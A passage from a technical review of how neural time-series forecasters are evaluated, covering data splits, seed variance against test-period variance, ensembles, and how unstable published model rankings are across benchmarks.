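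The design also gave blocked cross-validation some advantages over repeated holdout. Each round of blocked cross-validation trained on 80 percent of the available data, compared with 60 percent for repeated holdout. Its test blocks covered the whole period, while the random test periods in repeated holdout all fell within the last 40 percent and could overlap. Repeated holdout might close the gap with more repetitions and a wider range of dates.

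The two studies could also differ because of their inputs. Groundwater does not affect the weather, so unlike in Lusompa's autoregressive example, the noise in a test value cannot enter the inputs of later training windows. But a network that never sees past groundwater levels may predict too high or too low for months at a time, which produces the correlated errors that make shuffling unsafe. Doll and colleagues did not test shuffled cross-validation, so their results support using unbroken blocks but not shuffled windows.

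### Assigning whole series at random

A researcher with many separate series, such as one for each patient, machine or material sample, can randomly assign whole series to training or test before cutting them into windows. This keeps windows from test series out of training and preserves the order within each series.

Wieczorek, Kober-Czerny and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed time-series forecasting of perovskite photoluminescence stability*, used repeated random splits to study metal halide perovskites, a class of semiconductors for solar cells and displays. They aged samples with light and heat and recorded how brightly each one glowed under a laser. A network with convolutional and LSTM layers then forecast the brightness 1 to 72 hours ahead. Each of the 30 splits had 102 samples for training, 27 for validation and 34 for testing.

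The average error over all combinations of input length and horizon was 13.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across the splits. The network clearly beat the persistence forecast at long horizons but not at short ones, since brightness changed little within ten hours. Networks trained and tested on a single material group had average errors ranging from 7.8 percent for inorganic nanocrystals to 22.1 percent for inorganic thin films.

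The split kept each sample whole, but the samples were not fully independent. Wieczorek and colleagues deposited up to 45 samples of a material group on one glass plate, with composition or thickness changing gradually across it, and aged the whole plate together. No group has more than 45 samples, so each group probably came from a single plate. If so, nearly every test sample had close neighbors from the same plate in the training set, and those neighbors had gone through the same temperature changes and any equipment faults. The 13.8 percent is a fair estimate for another spot on a known plate, but it is probably too low for a new plate. Repeating the split 30 times does not fix this, because every split draws on the same plates.

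Holding out whole plates would be a harder test, but four plates are too few for a reliable estimate. Wieczorek and colleagues did train on some material groups and test on others. Forecasting worked between the two nanocrystal groups, which age in similar ways, and worked less well where the training data contained no similar behavior.

A split by series also leaves open how well a forecaster will do at a later date. Suppose a chain of 100 shops has a year of sales data:

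| Test set | Training set | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| All year, 20 shops | All year, the other 80 shops | How accurate are forecasts for a new shop in a year the network has already seen? |
| October to December, all shops | January to September, all shops | How accurate are forecasts for known shops in a later period? |
| October to December, 20 shops | January to September, the other 80 shops | How accurate are forecasts for a new shop in a later period? |

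If a heat wave or a price rise affects all the shops at once, the network can learn about it from the 80 training shops in the first row. The study of rainfall in Bangladesh had the same problem with weather stations that recorded the same day. For the perovskites, the relevant time is the age of the sample, which starts at zero for every new one. A laboratory forecasting a new sample would already have complete records of older samples, so assigning whole samples at random matches how it would use the network. This holds only if the new sample comes from a plate like those in the training data.

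## How large seed variance is beside the variance from the test period

Seed variance can be small by one reasonable standard and large by another. Papers that measure it often call it small.

### Two ratios

Let s be the standard deviation of the test error across seeds, m the mean error, and d the gap between the mean errors of two models. The relative spread is s/m, and the spread-to-gap ratio is s/|d|. If the two models have different standard deviations, s₁ and s₂, then s in the second ratio is their root mean square, √((s₁² + s₂²)/2).

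The relative spread describes how far a published figure would typically move if someone retrained the network. The spread-to-gap ratio describes how easily retraining could reverse a ranking. If errors are normally distributed, it fixes the chance that a single run of each model puts the worse one ahead:

| Spread-to-gap ratio | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong ranking | 0.2% | 8% | 24% | 36% | 44% |

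For the two S&P 500 LSTMs, with 30 and 10 units, the spread across seeds was about 1 percent of the mean error but 1.3 times the gap between the two models. These ratios differ so much because most of the error on a hard series comes from unpredictable noise, which raises every model's mean error by a similar amount and adds almost nothing to the gap between them.

The relative spread also depends on the error measure. A 2 percent spread in MSE is about a 1 percent spread in RMSE. The spread-to-gap ratio hardly changes, because squaring scales both by about the same factor.

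### An additive model of a score

A simple model separates the reasons why one score differs from another. Write the error of model m on test period p with seed s as

e = μ + aₘ + bₚ + cₘₚ + uₘₚₛ

- μ is the overall level of error.
- aₘ is the model effect, which says how much better or worse the model is on average.
- bₚ is the difficulty of the period for all models alike.
- cₘₚ is the interaction, or how much better or worse this model does in this period than aₘ and bₚ would predict.
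- uₘₚₛ is the seed effect.

When two models forecast the same period, μ and bₚ appear in both scores and cancel in the difference. This leaves the difference between their model effects, which the researcher wants to know, plus the differences between their interactions and between their seed effects. Averaging over many runs shrinks the seed effects but not the interaction, because every run of a model on that period contains the same cₘₚ. For example, if a network happens to suit a calm spring, its average score over 30 seeds still includes that advantage.

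Suppose three networks forecast umbrella sales in five different months, and each figure is an RMSE averaged over so many seeds that the seed effect is negligible:

| Month | A | B | C | B − A | C − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
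| Mean | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

B is worse than A in every month, and the standard error of the mean difference is only 0.03. Yet most readers would think the two indistinguishable if a paper printed 3.8 ± 1.6 for A and 4.1 ± 1.6 for B, because nearly all of the 1.6 comes from differences in difficulty between months, which both networks share. C has the same mean as B and almost the same spread, but its mean difference from A has a standard error of 0.39, so we can't tell from these five months whether A or C is better. Distinguishing the two cases requires the differences within each month, which paired tests use, rather than each model's spread across months.

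The model also shows how to spend a fixed number of training runs. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of σ_c for each model, independently from period to period, and the seed effect one of σ_u. With P periods and S seeds per period, the variance of the estimated gap is

2σ_c²/P + 2σ_u²/(P·S)

The first term depends only on the number of periods, P, and the second only on the total number of runs, P·S. If both standard deviations are 0.4 umbrellas, 30 runs of each network on a single month give a gap with a standard error of 0.58, and unlimited runs on that month would reduce it only to 0.57. Dividing the same 30 runs into three seeds on each of ten months gives 0.21. If a researcher instead tested each network on a different month, the month's difficulty would no longer cancel. If difficulty had a standard deviation of 1.5 umbrellas, the standard error would be about 2.2, however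 many seeds each network had.

These figures are optimistic because neighboring periods resemble each other and their training sets overlap. The additive form can also fail when errors grow with the level of the series, as in the COVID-19 data, because a constant percentage gap between two networks would then look like an interaction. Taking logarithms of the errors first turns the gap into a constant difference.

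### Measured seed spreads

The next table collects seed spreads from three recent papers. All errors are MSEs on standardized data.

*Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* presents EntroPE, a Transformer that cuts its input into segments of varying length. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* presents CoRE, which adds a correction to the output of an already trained forecaster and updates it during the test, as the true values arrive. COSA and TAFAS are earlier methods of the same kind.

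In the third source, *GNA*, Uhse (2026) trained a Transformer called GridTST with and without a retrieval layer. The layer, also called GNA, finds past windows that resemble the present one and gives the Transformer a record of what followed them. PEMS04 is a network of 307 road-traffic sensors that report every five minutes.

| Forecaster and dataset | Horizon (steps) | Seeds | Mean ± standard deviation | Relative spread | Compared with | Spread-to-gap ratio |
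|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntroPE, ETTh1 | 96 | 5 | 0.385 ± 0.004 | 1.0% | – | – |
| EntroPE, ETTh1 | 720 | 5 | 0.468 ± 0.013 | 2.8% | – | – |
| EntroPE, ETTm2 | average of four | 3 | 0.285 ± 0.001 | 0.4% | HDMixer, 0.284 | about 1.6 |
| EntroPE, Weather | average of four | 3 | 0.247 ± 0.001 | 0.4% | HDMixer, 0.256 | about 0.1 |
| CoRE on DLinear, ETTh1 | 96 | 10 | 0.4916 ± 0.0032 | 0.7% | COSA, 0.4922 | 5.3 |
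| CoRE on linear regression, ETTm1 | 192 | 10 | 0.4235 ± 0.0130 | 3.1% | TAFAS, 0.4148 | 1.5 |
| CoRE on DLinear, exchange rates | 96 | 10 | 0.0706 ± 0.0041 | 5.8% | COSA, 0.0816 | 0.4 |
| GridTST, ETTh1 | average of four | 3 | 0.455 ± 0.003 | 0.6% | GridTST with GNA, 0.460 | about 0.5 |
| GridTST, PEMS04 | average of four | 3 | 0.225 ± 0.045 | 20% | GridTST with GNA, 0.080 | 0.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The CoRE ratios use only CoRE's standard deviation, not that of the method it is compared with. The ratio for ETTm2 is rough because the paper rounds to three decimals, so the gap of 0.001 could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.002. Four of the five models in that comparison are within 0.002 of one another, with standard deviations of 0.001 or 0.002, so their ranking over three seeds is unreliable.

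The two ratios are nearly unrelated in this table. GridTST on PEMS04 has by far the largest relative spread, but GNA improves on it so much that no plausible draw of seeds would hide the difference. On ETTh1, CoRE's relative spread is under 1 percent, but comparing a single run of CoRE with a single run of COSA would rank them wrongly about 45 percent of the time. Ten seeds don't settle the order either, because the standard error of CoRE's mean (0.0010) is already larger than the gap between the two methods (0.0006).

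The spread-to-gap ratio needs the standard deviations of both models and can mislead when one is missing. Uhse removes parts of GNA one at a time, trains each reduced version with a single seed, and treats a change in error as real if it exceeds twice the standard deviation of the full model. That standard deviation is only 0.0001 on PEMS04, but the reduced versions may vary much more between seeds. Removing retrieval entirely raised the error by 117 percent with the one seed in that comparison, but by 181 percent on average over three seeds. This effect is large enough for the conclusion to hold anyway. The conclusion is less secure for the removal of one ranking step, which changed the error on PEMS04 by only 1.1 percent.

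### What makes the spread large or small

The benchmark papers usually train a separate network for each of four horizons and average the four errors, which smooths out part of the seed effect. For EntroPE on ETTh1, the standard deviations over five seeds were 0.004, 0.001, 0.004 and, at 720 steps, 0.013. If the four networks vary independently, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.0036, close to the 0.004 that the paper reports from three seeds. Using that 0.004 for the 720-step result alone would understate its spread by a factor of about three.

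With EntroPE, the spread across seeds is largest at a horizon of 720 steps on both hourly electricity-transformer datasets (ETTh1 and ETTh2) and on ETTm2, but a longer horizon does not always increase the spread. With CoRE on top of iTransformer, a Transformer that treats each variable as one unit, the standard deviation on ETTh1 was lower at 720 steps (0.0024) than at 96 (0.0034).

The CoRE experiments load the same trained forecaster every time, so the ten seeds appear to change only the small correcting component. CoRE's standard deviations therefore leave out the variation from training the forecaster, which may be why they stay modest at long horizons. For the same reason, they are not comparable with EntroPE's.

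The five-seed EntroPE experiment used one configuration for all datasets, while the main results used settings that the researchers tuned on validation data for each dataset and horizon. On ETTm2, the shared configuration averages 0.306 over the four horizons and the tuned settings average 0.285. That difference is about twenty times the tuned networks' seed standard deviation of 0.001. The tuned networks also varied less than the shared configuration, whose seed standard deviation would be 0.0034 if its horizons varied independently.

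**How much of the forecast the network has to learn.** Uhse found that the MSE of the plain GridTST varied between seeds by a median of 4 percent over twelve datasets, and that of GNA, the version with retrieval, by 0.3 percent. Both versions start from a persistence forecast and add the network's output, multiplied by a learned factor. Persistence predicts traffic poorly over eight hours, so the plain network has to supply almost the whole forecast itself. GNA can instead rely on recorded continuations of similar days. On PEMS04, the share it gives to persistence rather than to those continuations falls from 29 percent in the first hour to 3 percent in the second half of the forecast. Recorded values don't depend on starting weights, which probably explains much of the added stability.

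The twelve datasets fall into two groups, and the median of 4 percent lies between them. Six have relative spreads of 1.4 percent or less, and the other six range from 6.7 percent, for electricity consumption, to 20 percent, for PEMS04. Oddly, the published means and standard deviations imply that seed 2023 was clearly best on all six datasets with the larger spreads, and that the other two seeds were close together. On PEMS04, for example, seed 2023 gave an MSE of 0.174 while the mean of the three seeds was 0.225, so the other two runs must have averaged about 0.25.

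If the seeds were interchangeable and the datasets independent, the chance of the same seed doing best on all six would be 1 in 243. But the datasets aren't fully independent, because five of the six networks are the same size and a given seed may start them from similar weights. One lucky set of starting weights could explain most of the pattern, as could an unnoticed difference between the first batch of runs and the later ones. The 20 percent spread comes from one good result and two poor ones, so a larger experiment might find a quite different figure.

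A comparison between models can depend heavily on a single run. The main results table in *GNA* uses seed 2023 for every model that Uhse trained, and Uhse notes that this seed gives the plain GridTST its best result on the traffic data. The comparison there is therefore conservative, because it favors the baseline. The plain GridTST was also the unstable model. If the favored method had been the unstable one, a lucky seed would have exaggerated its advantage.

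### What changes when the period or the recording changes

All the spreads in the table come from fixed test sets. ETTh1 has 2,880 hourly test values, or 120 days. At a horizon of 720 hours, each forecast covers 30 days, so only four forecasts fit into the test set without overlapping. The program scores more than 2,000 windows, but they overlap and cover the same four months, and the ± 0.013 for EntroPE applies only to those months. In the CoRE paper's analysis of how errors relate to corrections, the exchange-rate data also contained too few non-overlapping windows for a reliable estimate at 720 steps.

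*SpikeProphecy*, the benchmark of neural recordings, still has the most direct comparison of seeds with test data. Its standard error across sessions was about a hundred times the seed spread. With 39 sessions, this implies that the standard deviation across individual sessions was roughly 600 times the seed spread (100 × √39).

Much of that variation comes from differences in difficulty that all models share, which cancel when the models are compared on the same sessions. The benchmark's scores by brain region provide a check on this. For Mamba, one of the seven networks, the average correlation between forecast and recorded activity was 0.175 in the motor cortex and 0.080 in the group of limbic and other regions. After a correction for differences in firing rate and regularity, the same regions were easy or hard to forecast for all seven networks. In the additive model, the difficulty effect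 is therefore large and its interaction with the choice of network is small, at least for regions. The networks shared an optimizer, a training schedule and a loss function, so their results may agree more than those of models from different laboratories would.

This is why the benchmark can distinguish some models even though scores vary greatly between sessions. Five of the seven networks score between 0.480 and 0.500. The other two, the LSTM at 0.441 and a spiking neural network at 0.430, score significantly lower (p < 10⁻⁷).

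Uhse's results show a large interaction between model and dataset, here used in place of test periods. GNA had a lower error than the plain GridTST with all three seeds on ten datasets, and a higher error with all three seeds on the other two, the hourly transformer datasets ETTh1 and ETTh2. Someone who tested only on those two could have trained hundreds of networks and concluded with great confidence that retrieval does harm. Datasets differ in more ways than two periods of one series do, so the size of this interaction doesn't carry over to periods.

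The cause Uhse proposes could also produce differences between test periods. In 720-step forecasts on ETTh1, the version with retrieval was 5.5 percent better over the first 96 steps and 16.5 percent worse from step 337 on. The retrieved continuations start near the current level of the series and then drift away from the true level. A method that copies the past should do well in months when the series returns to familiar levels and badly in other months.

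Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their model, HopFormer, on forecasts from successive starting dates and accounted for the dependence between those forecasts. HopFormer predicts part of a series from outside information, such as prices or promotions, and leaves the rest to a pretrained Transformer. The fairest comparison is with the same Transformer adapted directly to the series. On simulated electricity data, where the models received the true future values of the outside information, HopFormer lowered the scaled absolute error by 71.2 percent. The evidence for that gain held for every length of time block used in the analysis. On electricity prices the average error also fell, but the evidence was not stable across the analyses. On the other four datasets, all sales data, direct adaptation did better.

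HopFormer's headline result is a scaled error 7.64 percent lower on average across six datasets and ten other models. This average estimates the model's overall effect but does not show how that effect varies by dataset, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly claim a benefit that depends on the task. For someone forecasting one particular series, that variation matters more than the average.

In the groundwater study by Doll and colleagues, RMSE typically changed by a third or more from one test period to the next. That is also much larger than most of the relative seed spreads in the table, although some of the change came from the additional training data in the final test.

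### The earlier finding from machine learning in general

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured each source of random variation separately in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but none of their five tasks involved forecasting. The tasks were image classification, dividing images into labeled regions, two tasks on English sentences, and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. For each source, they trained with 200 different seeds while holding the other sources fixed. The whole study took about eight years of GPU time.

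Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, but half the variance is still 71 percent of the standard deviation, so their effect was far from negligible. The order of the training examples caused about as much variance as the starting weights, and so did repeating the hyperparameter search, on average. The sources interact, so their variances don't add up to the total.

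The researchers resampled with the bootstrap. From n examples, the program draws n at random with replacement, trains on those, and tests on the ones it never drew, which are about 37 percent of the data. Both the training set and the test set therefore change from run to run. On the three classification tasks, a simple formula for the size of the test set explained the resulting spread well. If a classifier is wrong with probability τ and its mistakes are independent, its measured error rate on n test examples has a standard deviation of

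√( τ(1 − τ)/n )

With an error rate of 10 percent and 10,000 test images, this is 0.3 percentage points.

The procedure assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Ordered data violate this assumption in two ways, with opposite effects. A bootstrap of overlapping windows would leak in the same way as a random split, making the scores too good and too similar. Bouthillier and colleagues note that correlated mistakes make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. If the correlation between the squared errors of neighboring hours were 0.9 and decayed geometrically with distance, the 2,880 test hours of ETTh1 would estimate the mean squared error about as precisely as 150 independent hours.

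The forecasting results agree with the direction of the finding but give no reason to carry over its two-to-one ratio. Test data mattered far more than seeds in *SpikeProphecy* and in the S&P 500 study, where the choice of days contributed about eight times as much uncertainty as the choice of 30 seeds. The GridTST results on traffic data suggest that seeds can sometimes matter much more than usual. Neither the GridTST study nor the EntroPE study varied the test period, so they cannot show whether seeds or the test period contributed more variance.

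The ratio also describes the score of one model at a time, so it includes the shared difficulty of each resampled dataset, which cancels when two models are compared on the same dataset. A comparison of models depends on the interaction between model and dataset. This interaction may be much smaller than the total variance from the data, as it was for the brain regions, or large enough to reverse the models' order, as it was for GNA.

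Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible at once, instead of repeating the training on one fixed split of the data. They report that this approximates an ideal procedure, in which every run has its own hyperparameter search, with 1/51 of the computation. The variance formula above shows why varying the split helps, because runs that share a test period also share its interaction, and repeating them cannot remove it. A forecaster can follow the advice by changing the seed and the cut-off date together, as long as every training value still comes before the test period.

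## How rankings of recurrent, convolutional and ensemble forecasters change

Studies that compare forecasters usually end in a ranking, and how secure each position is depends on the size of the gaps between forecasters relative to the spread across seeds. The 2021 benchmark by Chandra and colleagues (separate from their COVID-19 study) is a good test case because its tables give a mean and a 95 percent interval for every network, series and horizon, so readers can check each position. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, since it includes no Transformers and its networks are tiny.

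### Seven networks on seven series

The benchmark covers three recorded series (share prices, sunspots and a laser) and four noise-free series simulated from chaotic equations. Two of the seven networks are plain feedforward ones that differ only in how they are trained. One uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with the same step size for every weight, and the other uses Adam, which adapts the step size to each weight. The other five, all trained with Adam, are a simple recurrent network, a convolutional network, and plain, bidirectional and encoder-decoder LSTMs. Chandra and colleagues trained each network 30 times on a chronological 60/40 split, changing only the starting weights, and tested it at horizons of one to ten steps.

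The table gives the published ranks, with arrows marking corrections.

| Series | Feedforward, SGD | Feedforward, Adam | Simple recurrent | Convolutional | Plain LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | Encoder-decoder LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 7 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sunspots | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Laser | 7 | 6 → 5 | 5 → 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hénon (simulated) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
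| Lorenz (simulated) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mackey-Glass (simulated) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 → 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rössler (simulated) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean rank, published | 7.00 | 5.42 | 4.85 | 3.85 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| Mean rank, corrected | 7.00 | 5.29 | 5.00 | 4.14 | 2.43 | 2.00 | 2.14 |

On Mackey-Glass, the published table ranks both the convolutional network and the encoder-decoder first, and no model third. The overall test errors are 0.0868 for the convolutional network, 0.0765 for the bidirectional LSTM and 0.0602 for the encoder-decoder, so the convolutional network should be third. On the laser series, the table swaps the ranks of the simple recurrent network and the feedforward network trained by Adam. The corrections worsen the convolutional network's mean rank, but it stays fourth overall.

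Of the 42 pairs of adjacently ranked models in the corrected table, 15 are within two standard errors of each other, so the runs do not establish their order. With 30 runs, the standard error is the half-width of the published interval divided by 2.05. Only three series have a clear winner: the plain LSTM on the laser series, and the encoder-decoder on Hénon and Mackey-Glass. On share prices, the plain LSTM (0.0860 ± 0.0025) is not clearly ahead of the Adam-trained feedforward network (0.0885 ± 0.0011), which has no memory.

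Among the three LSTMs, the clear differences go around in a circle:

| Comparison | First-named network clearly better | Second-named network clearly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional against plain | Hénon, Mackey-Glass, Rössler | share prices, laser | sunspots, Lorenz |
| Plain against encoder-decoder | share prices, sunspots, laser | Hénon, Mackey-Glass | Lorenz, Rössler |
| Encoder-decoder against bidirectional | Hénon, Mackey-Glass | sunspots | share prices, laser, Lorenz, Rössler |

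Each of the three LSTMs wins more often than it loses against one of the other two, and loses more often than it wins against the other. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the bidirectional and encoder-decoder networks are best. This is a fair reading of the mean ranks, but seven series are too few to distinguish mean ranks of 2.00, 2.14 and 2.43.

The type of series seems to matter more. The plain LSTM clearly beats the encoder-decoder on all three recorded series, while the encoder-decoder wins or ties on all four simulated ones. Overfitting is a likely reason, because on each recorded series the encoder-decoder has a lower training error than the plain LSTM but a higher test error. The contrast is greatest on the laser series, where the encoder-decoder's error rises from 0.117 in training to 0.202 in testing, while the plain LSTM's changes little, from 0.195 to 0.191. The encoder-decoder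 is also a larger network, with two LSTMs and four hidden layers compared with the plain LSTM's single layer of ten cells, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its design.

The ranking also depends on the forecast horizon. On share prices, the bidirectional and plain LSTMs tie for the lowest error one step ahead, at 0.0127. Ten steps ahead, the bidirectional LSTM has the highest error of the seven models, 0.0409, and the Adam-trained feedforward network has the lowest, 0.0357. On the laser series, the convolutional network ranks last at one step, second at two steps and first at three.

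### What a single run would have shown

If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that one run of network A has a lower error than one run of network B is

P = Φ( (m_B − m_A) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Here m_A and m_B are the mean errors, s_A and s_B the standard deviations across runs, and Φ(z) the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The benchmark publishes 95 percent intervals, so their half-widths first have to be multiplied by √30/2.05, or about 2.7, to get standard deviations. The results for Mackey-Glass at ten steps are:

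| Network | Mean RMSE and 95% interval | Standard deviation across runs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder LSTM | 0.0271 ± 0.0040 | 0.0107 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.0359 ± 0.0026 | 0.0070 |
| Convolutional | 0.0364 ± 0.0017 | 0.0046 |
| Simple recurrent | 0.0615 ± 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

The bidirectional LSTM's mean is only 0.0005 lower than the convolutional network's, while their combined spread is 0.0083. If each network were run once, the bidirectional LSTM would come out ahead 52 percent of the time. Thirty runs do not settle the order either. If the true gap is 0.0005, a study would need about 2,200 runs of each network to have a good chance of detecting it, and a difference that small would hardly matter in use.

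The encoder-decoder outperforms the bidirectional LSTM on this test set, where their mean errors differ by a quarter, or 3.8 standard errors. But a researcher who trained each network once would have about a one-in-four chance of ranking them in the wrong order.

The simple recurrent network's RMSE barely varies between runs. Chandra and colleagues call a narrow interval a sign of robustness, but this network is consistently worse than the encoder-decoder, which would beat it in about 99.9 percent of single-run comparisons. That percentage is approximate, because RMSE cannot be negative and a standard deviation of 40 percent of the mean suggests a skewed distribution.

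All four networks may also be far from the best available. For the same series and horizon, the benchmark lists an error of 0.0028 for an earlier method, MultiTL-KELM, which is about a tenth of the encoder-decoder's error. Chandra and colleagues warn that such comparisons are not fair, since earlier researchers may have processed the data differently or reported only their best run.

### Why averaging networks lowers the error

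For a seed ensemble of M networks, let y be the observed value, fᵢ the forecast of member i, and f̄ the average forecast. Then

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The last term is the members' disagreement. Suppose the shop sells 20 umbrellas, and two networks forecast 17 and 21. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The ensemble forecasts 19, and each member is 2 away from it, so the disagreement is 4. The ensemble's squared error is 5 − 4 = 1.

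If the networks forecast 17 and 19 instead, their squared errors are still 9 and 1, but both forecasts are now too low. The ensemble forecasts 18, the disagreement is only 1, and the squared error is 4. An ensemble's squared error is therefore never higher than the average of its members' squared errors, but it can be higher than that of its best member.

Over many forecasts, what matters is how strongly the members' errors correlate. Suppose the errors average zero, each member's errors have variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

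(Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²) / M² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

More members shrink only the second term. If a typical error is 3 umbrellas and ρ is 0.8, the RMSE falls as follows:

| Members | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 3.00 | 2.85 | 2.75 | 2.72 | 2.68 |

Averaging two networks achieves half of the possible reduction in squared error, and averaging ten achieves 90 percent. The error floor, ρσ², consists of errors that all members share, such as those caused by unpredictable noise in the series or by a pattern the architecture cannot represent. On a hard series, these shared errors make up a large part of the total. For the S&P 500 ensembles, averaging ten networks reduced the error by only 0.16 and 0.26 index points relative to the average member, and the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.99 between members' errors.

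Averaging also makes the result more repeatable, because each seed shifts the forecasts differently and these deviations partly cancel. The standard deviation of the score falls roughly with the square root of the number of networks, so retraining a ten-network ensemble with ten new seeds would typically change its score by about a third as much as retraining a single network. The ensemble requires ten times as much training, and measuring its own spread with 30 repetitions would take 300 networks.

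### Comparing an ensemble with a single network

Comparing an ensemble of a paper's own model with single competing models combines the benefit of averaging with the benefit of the architecture. The next table splits the squared error of two hypothetical networks into a part that all seeds share and a part that depends on the seed.

| Network | Shared squared error | Squared error from the seed | RMSE, single network | RMSE, ensemble of ten |
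|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.68 |
| B | 7.6 | 0.6 | 2.86 | 2.77 |

An ensemble of A networks beats a single B network by 6 percent. It beats an ensemble of B networks by 3 percent, but a single A is 5 percent worse than a single B. The order reverses because A is less stable, so averaging removes more of its error. B is therefore the better choice for someone who can run only one network, and A for someone who can run ten.

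In a fair comparison, researchers give both architectures the same number of ensemble members, the same inputs and the same tuning effort, and do not pick seeds by test error. If computing time is limited, they can instead match total computing time, for example by comparing ten small networks with one large one. A random forest already averages many trees, so comparing it with one neural network also compares an ensemble with a single model.

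Lu, Meng and Chen (2026), in *ReNF*, build a kind of averaging into a single network. Their forecaster is a stack of blocks. The first block forecasts a short stretch of the future. Each later block receives the original inputs together with the previous block's forecast, and forecasts a longer stretch from the beginning. The last block covers the whole horizon. The idea comes from what they call the variance reduction hypothesis, which bounds the expected error at each step by

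σ + b + λ/√c

where σ is the noise in the data, b the model's bias, λ a bound on the size of the forecasts and c the number of forecasts combined. The proof assumes that the forecasts are independent, which the blocks' forecasts are not, since each feeds the next. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the bound as a motivation for the design and not as a guarantee.

They measured the gain by varying the number of forecasts at a horizon of 720 steps. All the errors are MSEs.

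| Dataset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 1.3% |
| ETTm1 | 0.411 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.406 | 0.404 | 0.401 | 2.4% |
| Traffic | 0.426 | 0.415 | 0.410 | 0.406 | 0.403 | 0.402 | 5.6% |

On Weather and Traffic, the gains shrink as forecasts are added, as they would in a simple average. On ETTm1, the sixth forecast helps as much as the second, which averaging alone would not produce. Each added forecast also makes the network one block deeper and gives it another training target. When Lu and colleagues kept the blocks but removed the intermediate forecasts, adding depth did not improve the network and sometimes made it worse. Depth alone therefore does not explain the gains, but this test does not separate the effect of combining forecasts from that of the additional training targets.

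A second piece of evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who calculated how accurate the network would be if someone who knew the true value picked the best of its forecasts at each time step. On ETTm1, this lowers the MSE from 0.331 to 0.225, and the MSE keeps falling as forecasts are added. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because adding forecasts cannot raise the MSE here, even if the new forecasts are poor.

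With one fixed seed, ReNF has a lower MSE than all nine competitors on seven of eight datasets. Part of that lead may come from weight averaging. ReNF keeps a running average of its weights during training and uses it for testing, whereas Lu and colleagues ran the competitors from their official code. They suggest that many published architectures may need retesting under more stable training. Giving every competitor the same weight averaging would show how much of the lead comes from ReNF's structure.

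### Fourteen datasets and no champion

The same uncertainty affects the rankings of current models. The papers that introduced PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer each reported the lowest MSE for its own model in more than 80 percent of tests. PatchTST and TimeXer are Transformers, and TimeMixer combines plain layers at several time resolutions. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) retested these three on 14 datasets, along with DLinear and another Transformer, iTransformer. For each model they searched 40 combinations of settings, chose the one with the lowest validation error and trained it with three seeds. In all, they trained more than 3,500 networks.

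No model won consistently, and small changes to the setup changed the winner. The table leaves out TimeMixer, which had failed runs on one dataset.

| Tests included | Lowest average MSE | Next lowest |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | iTransformer, 0.57 | TimeXer, 0.71 |
| Without MotorImagery | iTransformer, 0.48 | TimeXer, 0.49 |
| Six datasets, without the 96-step horizon | TimeXer, 0.435 | iTransformer, 0.437 |
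| Six datasets, without the 192-step horizon | TimeXer, 0.417 | iTransformer, 0.418 |
| Six datasets, without the 336-step horizon | DLinear, 0.335 | PatchTST, 0.357 |
| Six datasets, without the 720-step horizon | iTransformer, 0.318 | PatchTST, 0.322 |

MotorImagery, a health dataset with 64 variables, accounts for nearly all of iTransformer's lead in the first row because errors on it are so large that they dominate the average. DLinear ranks last of the four models in three of the last four rows but first when the 336-step horizon is left out, again because of one dataset, exchange rates. Its MSE on that dataset is 2.21 at 336 steps and 0.57 at 720, while the other three models have errors of about 0.9 to 1.2 at 336 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 at 720. DLinear's lower error at the longer horizon may reflect an unlucky choice of settings at 336 steps.

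The ranking also depends on whether models are compared by their mean error over three seeds or by their best seed. TimeMixer's average MSE over all datasets is 2,408, because at least one run on exchange rates failed badly. With the best seed, its average is 0.76, which puts it ahead of DLinear. On Beijing air-quality data, PatchTST ranks last by mean error (0.864) and second by best seed (0.576).

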